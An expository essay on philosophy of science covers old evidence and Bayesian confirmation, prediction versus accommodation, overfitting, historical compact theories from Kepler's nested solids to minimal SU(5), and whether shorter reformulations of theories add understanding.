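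*P*(*T* | *E*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*E* | *T*) / *P*(*E*).

If physicists in 1915 were already certain of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, *P*(*E*) and *P*(*E* | *T*) were both 1. Bayes' theorem then gives *P*(*T* | *E*) = *P*(*T*), so the evidence doesn't change the theory's probability. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, calls this result absurd. If the physicists were only almost certain, the probability would still barely change.

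A Bayesian could instead use the probability that people gave to *E* before they knew it. For a coin toss, that is the probability just before the toss. Glymour objects that the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion did not become known at any single moment. Leverrier's calculation relied on an unproved approximation, and Simon Newcomb used the same method around 1890 and got a substantially larger figure. A mathematical error could have accounted for the whole anomaly until 1912, when Eric Doolittle got nearly the same figure as Newcomb by another method. So it is unclear which year's beliefs a physicist in 1915 should have used.

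The best-known answer is that Einstein did discover something new in 1915, namely that his theory entails the old fact. On this view,

*P*(*T* | *E*, and *T* entails *E*) > *P*(*T* | *E*).

Glymour thought this was close to correct, though he believed that the connection had to be more than entailment. Daniel Garber developed the idea in 1983. Howson objects that an entailment is a piece of mathematics, whereas physicists have always taken Mercury's motion itself to be the evidence. He prefers to ask how probable the motion is under each theory if one leaves the measurement out of the background knowledge:

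new odds = old odds × *P*(*E* | *T*) / *P*(*E* | rival theory).

General relativity implies a remainder of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession, and Newton's theory implies zero. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 arcseconds, a measured remainder of 45 is about 4 × 10^17 times as probable under general relativity as under Newton's theory, a gain of about 58 bits. The real gain was smaller, because an unseen planet or a mistake in the calculations could also have produced a remainder.

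Howson's ratio measures how strongly Mercury's motion favours general relativity, and it does not depend on when anyone learned of that motion. Garber's answer explains why physicists became more confident in 1915 and not decades earlier. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, note that scholars have disagreed about the history of the case. But even if Einstein had used the remainder to choose among eight versions of his theory, identifying the version would have taken only three bits.

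A large ratio is also not enough by itself to justify believing a hypothesis. Howson gives the example of a hypothesis that combines an exact record of coin tosses with the claim that most of the Moon is green cheese. This hypothesis gives the record a probability of 1, so its ratio is enormous, but nobody should believe it.

### Overfitting

A correct prediction can still give readers information that the theory and the data alone don't. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines someone who watches 99 tosses of a coin, repeats the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Someone else predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 are correct. The people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at about 1/2 in the first case and close to 1 in the second. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is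 about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

Lange replied in 2001 that the difference disappears if the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Both people are then equally credible about the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern. Prediction mattered in Maher's version because the results looked random.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, or fitting the data so closely that the theory also fits their random errors. They compare two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before she builds hers. A reader who knows nothing else should expect Penny's theory to do better on new data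 than Annie's, because if Penny had overfitted the first part, her theory would probably have failed to predict the rest.

Sometimes the reader can check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to estimate how well a model will predict:

score = log *P*(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the logarithm is −30 for a curve with three parameters and −26 for one with ten. Their scores are −33 and −36, so the first curve should predict better although it fits worse. If readers can compare the scores of Penny's and Annie's theories, or if the two theories are identical, it no longer matters who predicted what. In other cases there is little risk of overfitting at all. Someone who measures a desk at 150 centimetres can conclude that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres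 wide without having predicted anything.

Douglas and Magnus doubt that such a score can fully replace prediction. An analyst could fix nine of a curve's ten parameters at convenient values and present it as a one-parameter model, and no formal rule determines when this is legitimate. People can also overfit explanatory theories to known phenomena, and there is no comparable score for those theories. Large neural networks can fit their data perfectly and still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) argues that this is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to predict better.

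This account also explains what the scientist in Douglas and Magnus's opening example does wrong. She secretly collects results, adjusts her theory to fit them, and then publishes a "prediction" of the same results. Her lie doesn't change how well the theory fits, but it stops readers from allowing for the risk that she overfitted.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight, so that similar properties recurred at intervals, and left gaps for elements that nobody had found. Chemists later filled three of the gaps with gallium (1875), scandium (1879) and germanium (1886). Maher argues that the first two discoveries transformed the opinion of chemists, who had been sceptical of the table but now expected someone to find the third element. Mendeleev's 1871 version already covered 62 elements, so two more would have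 made little difference if chemists had given all the evidence equal weight. The Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, four years before the discovery of germanium.

Scerri and Worrall point out that the Society awarded the medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who had essentially the same table but had predicted no new elements. In its citation, the Society praised the "marvellous regularity" among known elements and did not mention any new ones. Scerri and Worrall add that Mendeleev's record looks so good partly because people forget his failures. He predicted an atomic weight of 68 for gallium, and they give the measured value as 69.2. But he expected gallium to melt between 115 and 660 degrees Celsius, and it melts at 30. He later predicted elements lighter than hydrogen, which do not exist.

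The citation is good evidence against Maher's account of the medal, but it doesn't show that the predictions had no effect. The historian Stephen Brush found that chemistry journals mentioned Mendeleev's law much more often after the discovery of gallium. Scerri and Worrall dispute Brush's conclusion that chemists gave predictions extra weight, and Schindler (2007), in *The Heuristic Account and the Periodic Table*, criticises Scerri and Worrall's own use of the case. More frequent mentions show that chemists were paying attention, but not that they were convinced.

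Scerri and Worrall point out that Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction, so he could just as well have found it in 1868. They find it bizarre to suppose that gallium would then have supported the table significantly less. This is their best argument, and it does not depend on what chemists thought. It is convincing if Mendeleev could have built the same table without gallium. But if he had known about gallium, his readers would have had to work out whether he had arranged the table around it. Because gallium was discovered later, they could be sure he had not.

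### Showing that the facts could have disagreed

If a compact account is built wholly from known facts, its author must show that some of those facts were not needed to build it and could have contradicted it. Suppose a historian explains twelve revolutions by the same three conditions. If six cases are enough to define the conditions, and the other six then fit without any change to the definitions, the second six support the account much as new cases would. If the historian had to adjust a definition for every case, the account only summarizes the twelve, however short it is.

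Carrier also requires a hypothesis that explains one fact to explain at least one other, independent fact that a rival account gets wrong or does not cover. For Carrier, a lawful relation between two measured quantities is a single fact, so repeating the experiment does not provide a second one. Besides the outbreak of the revolutions, the historian would therefore need to explain something that existing theories could not, such as how long the revolutions lasted.

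An account that had to be altered to fit a known fact can still gain support from other evidence. Argon, discovered in the 1890s, had no place in Mendeleev's table, so chemists added a column for it. Douglas and Magnus note that this could have looked like a repair made only to save the table, but successful predictions of neon and similar gases soon followed.

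## What became of past theories that made the world too simple?

Chemists kept Mendeleev's table because it also fit elements discovered later. Other compact theories impressed people for similar reasons but were false or ruled out almost nothing. Some were overcompressed, meaning that their authors made them simpler than the facts allow by ignoring differences or forcing them to fit. But one formula that looked no more promising than the rest turned out to be right.

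### Kepler's nested solids

Before he had access to Brahe's records, Kepler wanted to know why there were exactly six planets, the number then known. In *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596), he answered that God had spaced them using the five regular solids, such as the cube, whose faces are identical regular polygons. Kepler put one solid in each of the five gaps between neighbouring planets. The outer planet's sphere passes through the solid's corners, and the inner planet's sphere touches its faces from inside.

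Each solid fixes the ratio between the radii of its inner and outer spheres. In a cube with sides of length *s*, the inner sphere has radius *s*/2 and the outer one has radius √3*s*/2, so the ratio is 1/√3, or about 0.577. Because a planet's distance from the Sun varies, Kepler made each sphere a shell thick enough to contain the whole orbit. In his theory, the solid's ratio should therefore equal the inner planet's greatest distance from the Sun divided by the outer planet's least distance.

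| Gap | Solid | Ratio from the solid | Ratio from modern measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn to Jupiter | cube | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Jupiter to Mars | tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| Mars to Earth | dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.736 |
| Earth to Venus | icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.741 |
| Venus to Mercury | octahedron | 0.577 | 0.650 |

Kepler's theory reduced the number of planets and their spacing to one geometrical idea. It also had plenty of empirical content, since it ruled out a seventh planet. Kepler knew this, and when he heard in 1610 that Galileo had found four new planets, he worried about his scheme until he learned that they were moons of Jupiter.

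The fit is less impressive than it looks. Kepler could have arranged the solids in 120 orders, which give 30 different sequences of ratios because the cube and the octahedron share one ratio and the dodecahedron and the icosahedron share another. Picking the best of these sequences takes about 5 bits, and even the best is wrong by up to 11%. In 1596 Kepler could reasonably blame the poor measurements of the time, but he could no longer do so once he had Brahe's records. In *Harmonice Mundi* (1619), the book that contains his third law, he accepted that the solids alone did not fix the distances and added musical ratios to account for the rest.

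Kepler never gave up his elegant theory that there are six planets because the five regular solids fit between their orbits. William Herschel refuted it in 1781 by discovering Uranus, a seventh planet, since there is no sixth regular solid to put inside its orbit.

### The Titius–Bode rule

In 1766 Johann Titius noticed another pattern in the planets' distances, which Johann Bode later made popular. In astronomical units (the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), the rule is

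*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^*n*,

where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Nobody knew of a planet for *n* = 3. Mercury should have *n* = −1, but that gives 0.55, so users of the rule dropped the second term for Mercury alone.

| Body | Rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
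| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Uranus's distance from the Sun was within about 2% of the value predicted by Titius's rule, which encouraged astronomers to organise a search of the gap between Mars and Jupiter. Giuseppe Piazzi then found Ceres there. Titius had used neither body to build the rule, so both were real predictive successes. Adams and Leverrier later used the rule for a first guess at Neptune's distance, but Neptune is almost nine astronomical units closer to the Sun than the rule predicts.

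Ceres was weaker evidence for the Titius–Bode rule than it seemed, because it fits a vaguer claim almost as well. If each planet were farther out than the last by a roughly constant factor, a body between Mars and Jupiter would lie at about √(1.52 × 5.20), or 2.81 astronomical units. Uranus favours the rule more clearly, because applying the ratio of Saturn's distance to Jupiter's a second time would put the next planet too close to the Sun, at about 17.6.

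Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, tested whether the Solar System fits a Titius-Bode rule unusually well. They generated imaginary systems of nine planets at random distances and discarded those whose planets were too close together to have stable orbits. They used nine versions of this condition, one of which allowed any spacing, and kept 4,096 systems for each. They fitted the formula *a* + *bc*^*i* to every system, with the best *a*, *b* and *c* for each. The Solar System fitted better than the average random system when any spacing was allowed, but only about as well under the stricter conditions. If the minimum gap between a planet and its neighbours is a fixed fraction of the planet's distance from the Sun, tightly packed planets end up at distances that grow by a constant factor.

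Hayes and Tremaine also allowed the exceptions that people had made for the real planets. Each system could have one gap and leave out up to three planets, so they chose the best of 260 fits. The Solar System now did 10 to 30 times better than the average random system. They considered this unfair, since earlier astronomers had picked those exceptions to suit our planets.

Earlier statisticians had reached very different verdicts. In 1969 I. J. Good compared the rule with random distances and calculated that the data favoured a real law by a factor of 300 to 700. In 1971 Bradley Efron compared it with the hypothesis that the gaps between planets always grow with distance, and got a factor of only 8 to 5. Hayes and Tremaine reject Efron's alternative too, because it has no physical basis. The strength of the evidence for the rule thus depended on which alternative it was compared with.

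Astronomers have since looked for the pattern around other stars. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation* (2020) compares real systems with 900 random ones and concludes that the orbital periods in systems that fit the rule are not random. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) makes a similar comparison with 4,000 artificial systems, but acknowledges Hayes and Tremaine's finding that more realistic random systems fit about as well as some real ones. Planets that disturb one another would produce regular spacing without any formula, so this evidence doesn't justify reviving the original rule.

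### Circles of five

In 1819 the entomologist William Sharp Macleay began to arrange animals in circles. In his quinarian system, every group contains five subgroups, arranged in a ring by resemblance, and each subgroup contains five more. Vertebrates, for example, divide into mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. If naturalists knew of only four subgroups, they assumed the fifth remained to be found.

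The system was meant to reduce the whole animal kingdom to one repeated diagram. Several British naturalists believed the diagram was nature's actual plan, and William Swainson spread it widely through books on birds.

The system forbade a group with six natural subgroups, but a naturalist who found six could merge two of them, because nobody had an independent rule for what counted as one subgroup. There are 140 ways to combine seven kinds of beetle into five groups, and 12 ways to place the five groups round a circle. That makes 1,680 possible diagrams, even before allowing for vacant places, and one of them will probably look natural. Swainson even held that the basic number was three, and reached five by dividing one of the three groups into three more.

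A quinarian vacancy carried much less information than a gap in Mendeleev's table. An animal that fitted would fill the vacancy, and if none was found, it could stay empty.

Some naturalists objected to the quinarian system, which arranged animals in circles of five, while it was still popular. Hugh Strickland argued in the early 1840s that naturalists should discover the arrangement of species by observation, as surveyors map a coastline, without expecting it to be symmetrical. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) gave a reason to expect irregularity. If species descend from common ancestors, the number of branches depends on which lineages happened to split and survive. Zoologists stopped using the circles, although no discovery had refuted them.

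### Eddington's 136 and 137

Arthur Eddington was one of the leading astronomers of the early twentieth century. From 1929 until his death in 1944 he tried to derive the basic constants of physics by reasoning alone. One of them is the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetic forces. It has no units, so its value does not depend on whether people measure in metres or miles. Kragh (2015), in *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*, reproduces Eddington's first result for its inverse:

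16 + ½ × 16 × (16 − 1) = 136.

A 16-by-16 table that is symmetrical about its diagonal has 136 independent entries. Eddington connected the number 16 with Paul Dirac's equation for the electron. Experiments indicated a value near 137, but Eddington wrote, "I cannot persuade myself that the fault lies with the theory." He soon decided that the value was exactly 137, because he thought the count should increase by one to account for the fact that particles of the same kind can't be told apart. According to *Eddington & Uncertainty*, he moved to 137 in 1930, returned to 136 in 1931 and then settled on 137 for good.

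Eddington continued to use 136 in other calculations, including his figure for the number of protons and electrons in the universe, 2 × 136 × 2^256, or about 3 × 10^79. He also derived the gravitational constant, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, and the Hubble constant, which relates a galaxy's distance to the speed at which it recedes. If his theory had been right, it would have replaced a table of measurements with a few principles.

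Eddington claimed to have derived 137 by pure deduction. *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics* objects that in his last book, *Fundamental Theory*, he took the constant as a first principle instead of deriving it. *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* describes a conference at which his colleagues politely told him that his approach contradicted ordinary quantum mechanics and relativity. In 1931 Hans Bethe and two other young physicists got a parody published in a German journal. They "derived" 137 from the temperature of absolute zero, −273 degrees Celsius, by noting that 2 × 137 − 1 = 273. The size of a degree Celsius is a human convention, so their result, though about as neat as Eddington's, could only be a coincidence.

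Each of Eddington's numbers ruled out every other value. The inverse fine-structure constant is now known to be 137.036, which differs from his 137 by more than a million times the measurement uncertainty. But his method let him choose what to count and what to add, and he used that freedom when measurements contradicted his results.

The Hubble constant is the clearest evidence that Eddington was fitting his theory to known results, whether or not he realised it. Kragh lists his calculated value as 572 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years), when astronomers had measured 560. The measured value was too high because astronomers had misjudged the distances of galaxies, and the modern value is around 70. A derivation from correct principles should have given a value near 70, about an eighth of what astronomers measured in the 1940s.

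### Balmer's formula

Hydrogen gives off light at certain wavelengths only, which appear as separate lines in its spectrum. Anders Ångström had measured four of them very accurately. In 1885 Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, looked for a common factor and found that the wavelengths were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of the same number, 3645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Writing 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32 reveals the pattern. The numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is smaller than its numerator by 4:

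wavelength = 3645.6 × *m*² / (*m*² − 4).

Balmer had no idea why this should hold. The formula summarized four measurements, and it might have been a coincidence of the kind that Bethe and his friends would later mock. But no line differed from the formula by more than about one part in 40,000, which Balmer thought was within the error of measurement. There are 140 fractions from 1 up to 2 with denominators no larger than 21. A number chosen at random in that range would come as close to one of them only about 1% of the time, so finding several such matches by luck was unlikely, even allowing for Balmer's search.

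With *m* = 7 the formula gives a fifth line at 3969.65 ångströms. Balmer did not know of this line and suspected that the formula might not apply there. His colleague Eduard Hagenbach then told him that astronomers had already measured it and several more, some of them in the light of white stars. All agreed with the formula to within 0.1%. Balmer had used none of these lines to derive the formula, so they were a real test of it. He listed wavelengths up to *m* = 17 and stated that no line in the series could lie below 3645.6 ångströms. *Zweite Notiz über die Spectrallinien des Wasserstoffs*, his follow-up note, reports that further stellar lines also fitted, with a small discrepancy that grew with *m*.

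Balmer also guessed that the 4 was the square of 2, and that replacing it with the square of another whole number *n* might give other series with the same constant. That guess was half right. For *n* = 3 and *m* = 4 his version gives 8,333 ångströms, but the line that Friedrich Paschen found in 1908 is at about 18,750. The correct general formula, which grew out of work by Johannes Rydberg, is

1/wavelength = *R* (1/*n*² − 1/*m*²),

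so Balmer's constant equals *n*²/*R* and has to change from one series to the next. His four lines all had *n* = 2 and could not have told him this.

The formula was correct, but physicists used it for 28 years without knowing why it worked. Niels Bohr explained it in 1913 with a model of the atom in which the electron can have only certain energies. An atom emits light when its electron drops from one of these energies to a lower one, and *n* and *m* number the two energies. Bohr calculated *R* from the electron's mass and charge, the speed of light and Planck's constant, all of which physicists had measured in other ways.

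### The unified theory that predicted proton decay

Georgi and Glashow's 1974 theory, known as minimal SU(5) after its symmetry group, fitted the known particles surprisingly well. It also explained why electric charges come in fixed proportions. Its symmetry puts a positron (the electron's positively charged counterpart), an antineutrino and three varieties of one type of quark into a single family, and the charges in a family must add up to zero. If the positron has charge 1, the antineutrino 0 and each quark *q*, then

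3*q* + 1 + 0 = 0,

so *q* = −1/3, which is the charge that physicists had already assigned to that quark. In the separate theories of the three forces, nothing connected the two charges.

The theory also fixed the value of the weak mixing angle, which describes how the electromagnetic and weak forces combine. As Georgi and Glashow recount in *Unified theory of elementary-particle forces* (1980), the prediction for the square of its sine was about 0.20 when the best measurement was 0.35. By 1980 the measurement had fallen to 0.23, give or take 0.02. Better experiments had brought the measurement closer to an unchanged prediction, the reverse of what happened with Eddington's 136.

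Because Georgi and Glashow's theory put quarks in the same family as positrons, it also predicted that a quark can turn into a positron, so a proton can decay. The separate theories did not allow this, although Jogesh Pati and Abdus Salam had already suggested in 1973, from a different unified model, that protons might be unstable. Georgi and Glashow predicted a lifetime of about 10^31 years. Experimenters could test this by watching many protons at once. In 1,000 tons of matter, which contain about 5 × 10^32 protons and neutrons, about 50 should decay each year.

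To look for proton decay, physicists from Irvine, Michigan and Brookhaven filled a tank in a salt mine near Cleveland with 8,000 tons of water and watched for flashes of light. By the time they had results, better data on the strong force had reduced the proton's predicted lifetime to about 2 × 10^29 years. Physics Today's *Proton decay not seen at predicted rate* reported in September 1983 that they should have seen nearly 1,000 decays of the main kind, into a positron and a pion, in 130 days, but had seen none.

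The prediction was uncertain because nobody could calculate exactly how quarks move inside a proton. A widely accepted estimate put the uncertainty at a factor of 50. Even with the longest lifetime in that range, there should have been at least 11 decays, and the chance of seeing none when 11 are expected is about 1 in 60,000. The experimenters concluded with 90% confidence that the lifetime for this kind of decay was at least 10^32 years. Georgi held out for a time, arguing that better calculations might lengthen the predicted lifetime considerably.

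*With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link* later gave (6 to 10) × 10^31 years as a cautious upper end for the predicted proton lifetime. Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020), in *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0*, found no decay into a positron and a pion in data from the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan, though they had nearly 400 times as much data as the first 130 days in the salt mine had produced. They set the present lower limit of 2.4 × 10^34 years, far above the prediction. The mixing angle eventually counted against the theory as well. According to *Supersymmetry and Grand Unification*, a review from the 1990s, the measured value alone was enough to exclude the minimal version.

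Theorists could have saved SU(5) by adding particles too heavy for anyone to have detected. Physics Today complained that this made it too easy to match almost any proton lifetime and would sacrifice the clean prediction of the mixing angle. Some theorists built more elaborate theories anyway. One of the simplest, minimal supersymmetric SU(5), gives every known particle a heavier partner and favours a different kind of proton decay. Murayama and Pierce's *Not Even Decoupling Can Save Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* showed that the absence of that decay excludes this theory too.

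### Could anyone have told at the time?

| Theory | Choices open to its author | Facts not used to build it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's solids | 30 sequences of ratios | a seventh planet | false |
| Titius–Bode rule | three numbers, a gap, an exception for Mercury | Uranus and Ceres fitted, Neptune did not | false, though spacing is roughly regular |
| Quinarian system | which groups to merge, split or leave vacant | no test that anyone agreed on | nearly empty |
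| Eddington's numbers | what to count and what to add | better values of the constants | false |
| Balmer's formula | one number and a pattern of fractions | at least five more lines fitted | true for its series, explained 28 years later |
| Minimal SU(5) | very few | mixing angle came close, protons did not decay | false |

The explanatory virtues were a poor guide to whether a theory was true. Kepler and Eddington offered deep reasons for their numbers and were wrong, while Balmer was right without offering any. SU(5) was the most unified of the six theories and explained the charges of particles, but it was false. Early success wasn't reliable either, since the Titius–Bode rule had passed both of its tests by 1801.

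An astronomer of 1801 could still have seen that that rule fit its data less closely than a formula like Balmer's. The rule missed Mars and Saturn by 4 or 5%, and astronomers already knew the relative distances of the planets much more accurately than that, so as an exact law it was false from the beginning. The claim that survived, that planets lie somewhere near the stated distances, rules out much less. Balmer's formula matched every one of Ångström's lines to within measurement error.

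People at the time could also see how each theory's defenders responded to contrary evidence. Eddington found a new argument for each new value of the fine-structure constant, and the quinarians could always leave a place in their system vacant. Defenders of minimal SU(5) had less room to adjust, because its predicted proton lifetime had been published before anyone built the detector. These responses can help distinguish flexible theories from rigid ones, but not true theories from false ones. Until 1983, nobody could have known from the form of SU(5) that it would fail.

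These signs come from six cases whose outcomes are already known, and it is easy to find signs that fit so few cases. The cases historians remember are also an unusual sample. Nobody has counted the forgotten formulas, but suppose that scientists propose 1,000 false formulas and five true ones, and that a false formula has a 1% chance of passing two tests by luck. About ten false formulas will then pass along with the five true ones, so a formula that passes both tests is still twice as likely to be false as true. Anyone who studies only the famous successes will think that passing two tests is far more reliable evidence than it is.

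It would be fairer to judge theories that are still undecided and write down the verdict before the evidence arrives. Other unified theories would be good candidates. *The next-generation liquid-scintillator neutrino observatory LENA* (2011) gives predicted proton lifetimes from 10^30 to 10^36 years for extensions of SU(5), and the Super-Kamiokande limit has excluded only part of that range. *50 Years of SUSY and SUGRA, circa 1974-2024, and Future Prospects* (2026) describes a variety of supersymmetric versions as still consistent with the data.

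## What is a shorter account worth if it adds no facts?

Balmer's formula for the hydrogen lines can be restated as a formula for one over the wavelength. Both versions give the same wavelengths for Balmer's series, but they lead to different guesses about other series. Replacing the 4 in each formula with a 9 and keeping the constant gives the wrong lines in Balmer's version and the right ones in the restated version. The restatement added no facts about hydrogen, but it made new ones easier to discover.

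### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that to understand something is to have a compressed representation of it. One person understands a subject better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't help a student pass a logic exam.

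Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised a long logic proof word for word to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and can work out the rest. Both can write down the same proof, but the logician needs to remember much less.

This account has trouble with compression that doesn't aid understanding. A rule for repeated strings of symbols could also shorten the proof, and Wilkenfeld accepts that remembering such a rule would not help anyone understand the proof. He replies that understanding depends on what people can use to reconstruct information, and that people rarely store proofs in this way. But people do use shorthand, and by his definition, someone who memorised Brahe's records in the stenographer's shorthand would seem to understand the planets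 slightly better than someone who memorised them in full.

Queloz and Beckmann avoid this result by denying that compression and understanding are the same thing. On their account, people understand a subject when they have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. The model lets them predict what they would otherwise have to store separately, so they can describe the subject briefly. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding.

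They also discuss an example from logic, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys had used in 1993. Logicians normally use several connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one is enough, written ↑ and meaning "not both". The list of connectives shrinks to a single symbol, but "*A* or *B*" becomes

(*A* ↑ *A*) ↑ (*B* ↑ *B*),

and "*A* if and only if *B*" takes eleven strokes and twelve letters. In the two-part code, *L*(*H*) falls while *L*(*D*|*H*) rises. For everyday reasoning the new notation is a false economy. For someone studying logic itself, it was a real discovery that one connective is enough.

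Queloz and Beckmann add that people have social reasons to want short accounts. A doctor may have only a minute to show a patient that a diagnosis is sound, and a teacher has to convey a subject in a limited number of lessons. Many neural networks and climate models predict well but are too complicated for either purpose. A restatement that more people can learn and check is therefore valuable even if it predicts nothing new.

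### Progress without new knowledge

Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when scientific knowledge accumulates. On this account, counting the grains of sand on a stretch of beach is progress, though he calls it slight. Dellsén argues in *Scientific Progress* that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. His main example of progress without new knowledge is Einstein's 1905 paper on the random motion of small particles in a liquid.

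Einstein derived this motion from the theory that heat is the movement of molecules. Many physicists still doubted the theory, and Einstein wrote that he had too little information to say whether the motion was the "Brownian motion" that others had observed. Dellsén concludes that Einstein knew neither that the theory was true nor that the phenomenon was real. He had found only the connection between them, yet the paper is widely regarded as a great advance.

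A defender of Bird could say that Einstein did gain some knowledge, because he learned that the theory would explain the motion if the theory were true and the motion real. Dellsén answers with the example of Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar who believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. If Oresme had invented a false theory that would explain this, he would have gained the same kind of conditional knowledge, but nobody would call it progress.

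The comparison also shows a limit of Dellsén's account. The difference between Einstein and the imagined Oresme is that Einstein's theory was true, but physicists in 1905 could not yet be sure of that. A scientist with a false theory may have the same sense of understanding. Einstein also did more than restate the theory of heat, by calculating that a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should drift about six times its own width in a minute. This already followed from the theory, but nobody had worked it out, and experimenters could check it.

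### The same mechanics in two forms

Physicists have several versions of classical mechanics that agree about how things move. Take a pendulum, a weight of mass *m* on a light, rigid rod of length *l*, at an angle *θ* from the vertical. In Newton's version, a physicist lists the forces on the weight, which are gravity and the pull *T* of the rod. If *x* is the weight's sideways position and *y* its height, then

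*m* *x*″ = −*T* sin *θ*

*m* *y*″ = *T* cos *θ* − *m* *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, one dash marks a rate of change and two dashes mark an acceleration. The physicist then uses the fixed length of the rod to eliminate *T*, which leaves *θ*″ = −(*g*/*l*) sin *θ*.

In the version that Joseph-Louis Lagrange developed in the eighteenth century, the physicist starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

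*L* = ½ *m* *l*² *θ*′² + *m* *g* *l* cos *θ*.

One general rule then gives the equation of motion. The rate of change of ∂*L*/∂*θ*′ must equal ∂*L*/∂*θ*, so

*m* *l*² *θ*″ = −*m* *g* *l* sin *θ*.

Dividing by *m* *l*² gives the same equation as before. For a rod one metre long, both versions predict that a small swing takes two seconds, there and back. No measurement of the pendulum's motion could support one version over the other.

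Which method is more useful depends on the problem. Lagrange's method never requires the physicist to find *T*, which saves a lot of work when a machine has many rods and joints. Newton's method is better for an engineer who wants to know whether the rod will snap, because that depends on *T*.

In *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, Hunt (2020) uses equivalent versions of a theory to argue against Kareem Khalifa's view that a good enough account of explanation covers everything important about understanding why something happens. Equivalent versions describe exactly the same world, so Hunt argues that they provide the same explanations. But someone can understand a motion through one version without understanding it through the other, and showing that the two are equivalent takes real insight. Hunt concludes that the versions must differ in the understanding they provide. His argument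 assumes that an explanation consists of facts about the world, regardless of their presentation. A philosopher who counts the presentation as part of the explanation could accept Hunt's examples and reject his conclusion.

Hunt's own example compares Lagrange's version with William Rowan Hamilton's, which uses momentum in place of velocity. A planet shows the difference. If *r* is its distance from the Sun, *φ* its direction and *M* the Sun's mass, then

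*L* = ½ *m* (*r*′² + *r*² *φ*′²) + *G* *M* *m* / *r*.

The direction *φ* does not appear in *L*, only its rate of change does. It follows that the quantity *m* *r*² *φ*′ stays constant, which is Kepler's law of equal areas. In Hamilton's version the physicist can replace this quantity with a fixed number *α* from the start:

*H* = *p*² / 2*m* + *α*² / (2*m* *r*²) − *G* *M* *m* / *r*,

where *p* is the planet's momentum towards or away from the Sun. Only the distance and its momentum remain, so a problem about motion in a plane has become one about motion along a line. In Lagrange's version *φ*′ is still a variable, because the planet speeds up and slows down. A student who substitutes the constant into *L* before deriving the equations even gets a force with the wrong sign.

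*Epistemic Dependence and Understanding* makes the same case for symmetry arguments in chemical physics, and Hunt's *Symmetry and Reformulation* extends it to Arabic and Roman numerals. XLVII times XIX is the same product as 47 times 19, but a child who knows the multiplication table up to nine can work out only the second by the usual method.

Whether two versions are equivalent can also be disputed. In *Hamiltonian Privilege* (2023), Hunt and his co-authors argue that Hamilton's version covers every system that Lagrange's does, and some that Lagrange's does not. If they are right, the two versions are restatements of each other only for the systems that both cover.

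### Learning from data one already has

A thinker with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from a shorter account that adds no facts, because it could work out every consequence of what it knew at once, but people and computers can't do this. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes, and the number alone is enough to determine them, yet most readers will learn something when told that they are 89 and 97. A computer can instantly multiply two primes that are hundreds of digits long, but much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to recover such primes from their product.

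The standard theory of information ignores this difference. Claude Shannon's entropy, *H*(*X*), is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome of *X* with the best possible code. For any fixed calculation *f*,

*H*(*f*(*X*)) ≤ *H*(*X*),

so calculating cannot increase the amount of information. A related theorem, the data processing inequality, states that no processing of data can increase the information they contain about their source. Yet the chess program AlphaZero started from little more than the rules of the game and, by playing against itself, acquired megabytes of useful strategy.

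*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) resolves the conflict by measuring information for an observer with limited computing time. It adapts the two-part code by allowing only programs that run within a time limit and choosing the one that gives the shortest total length on average.

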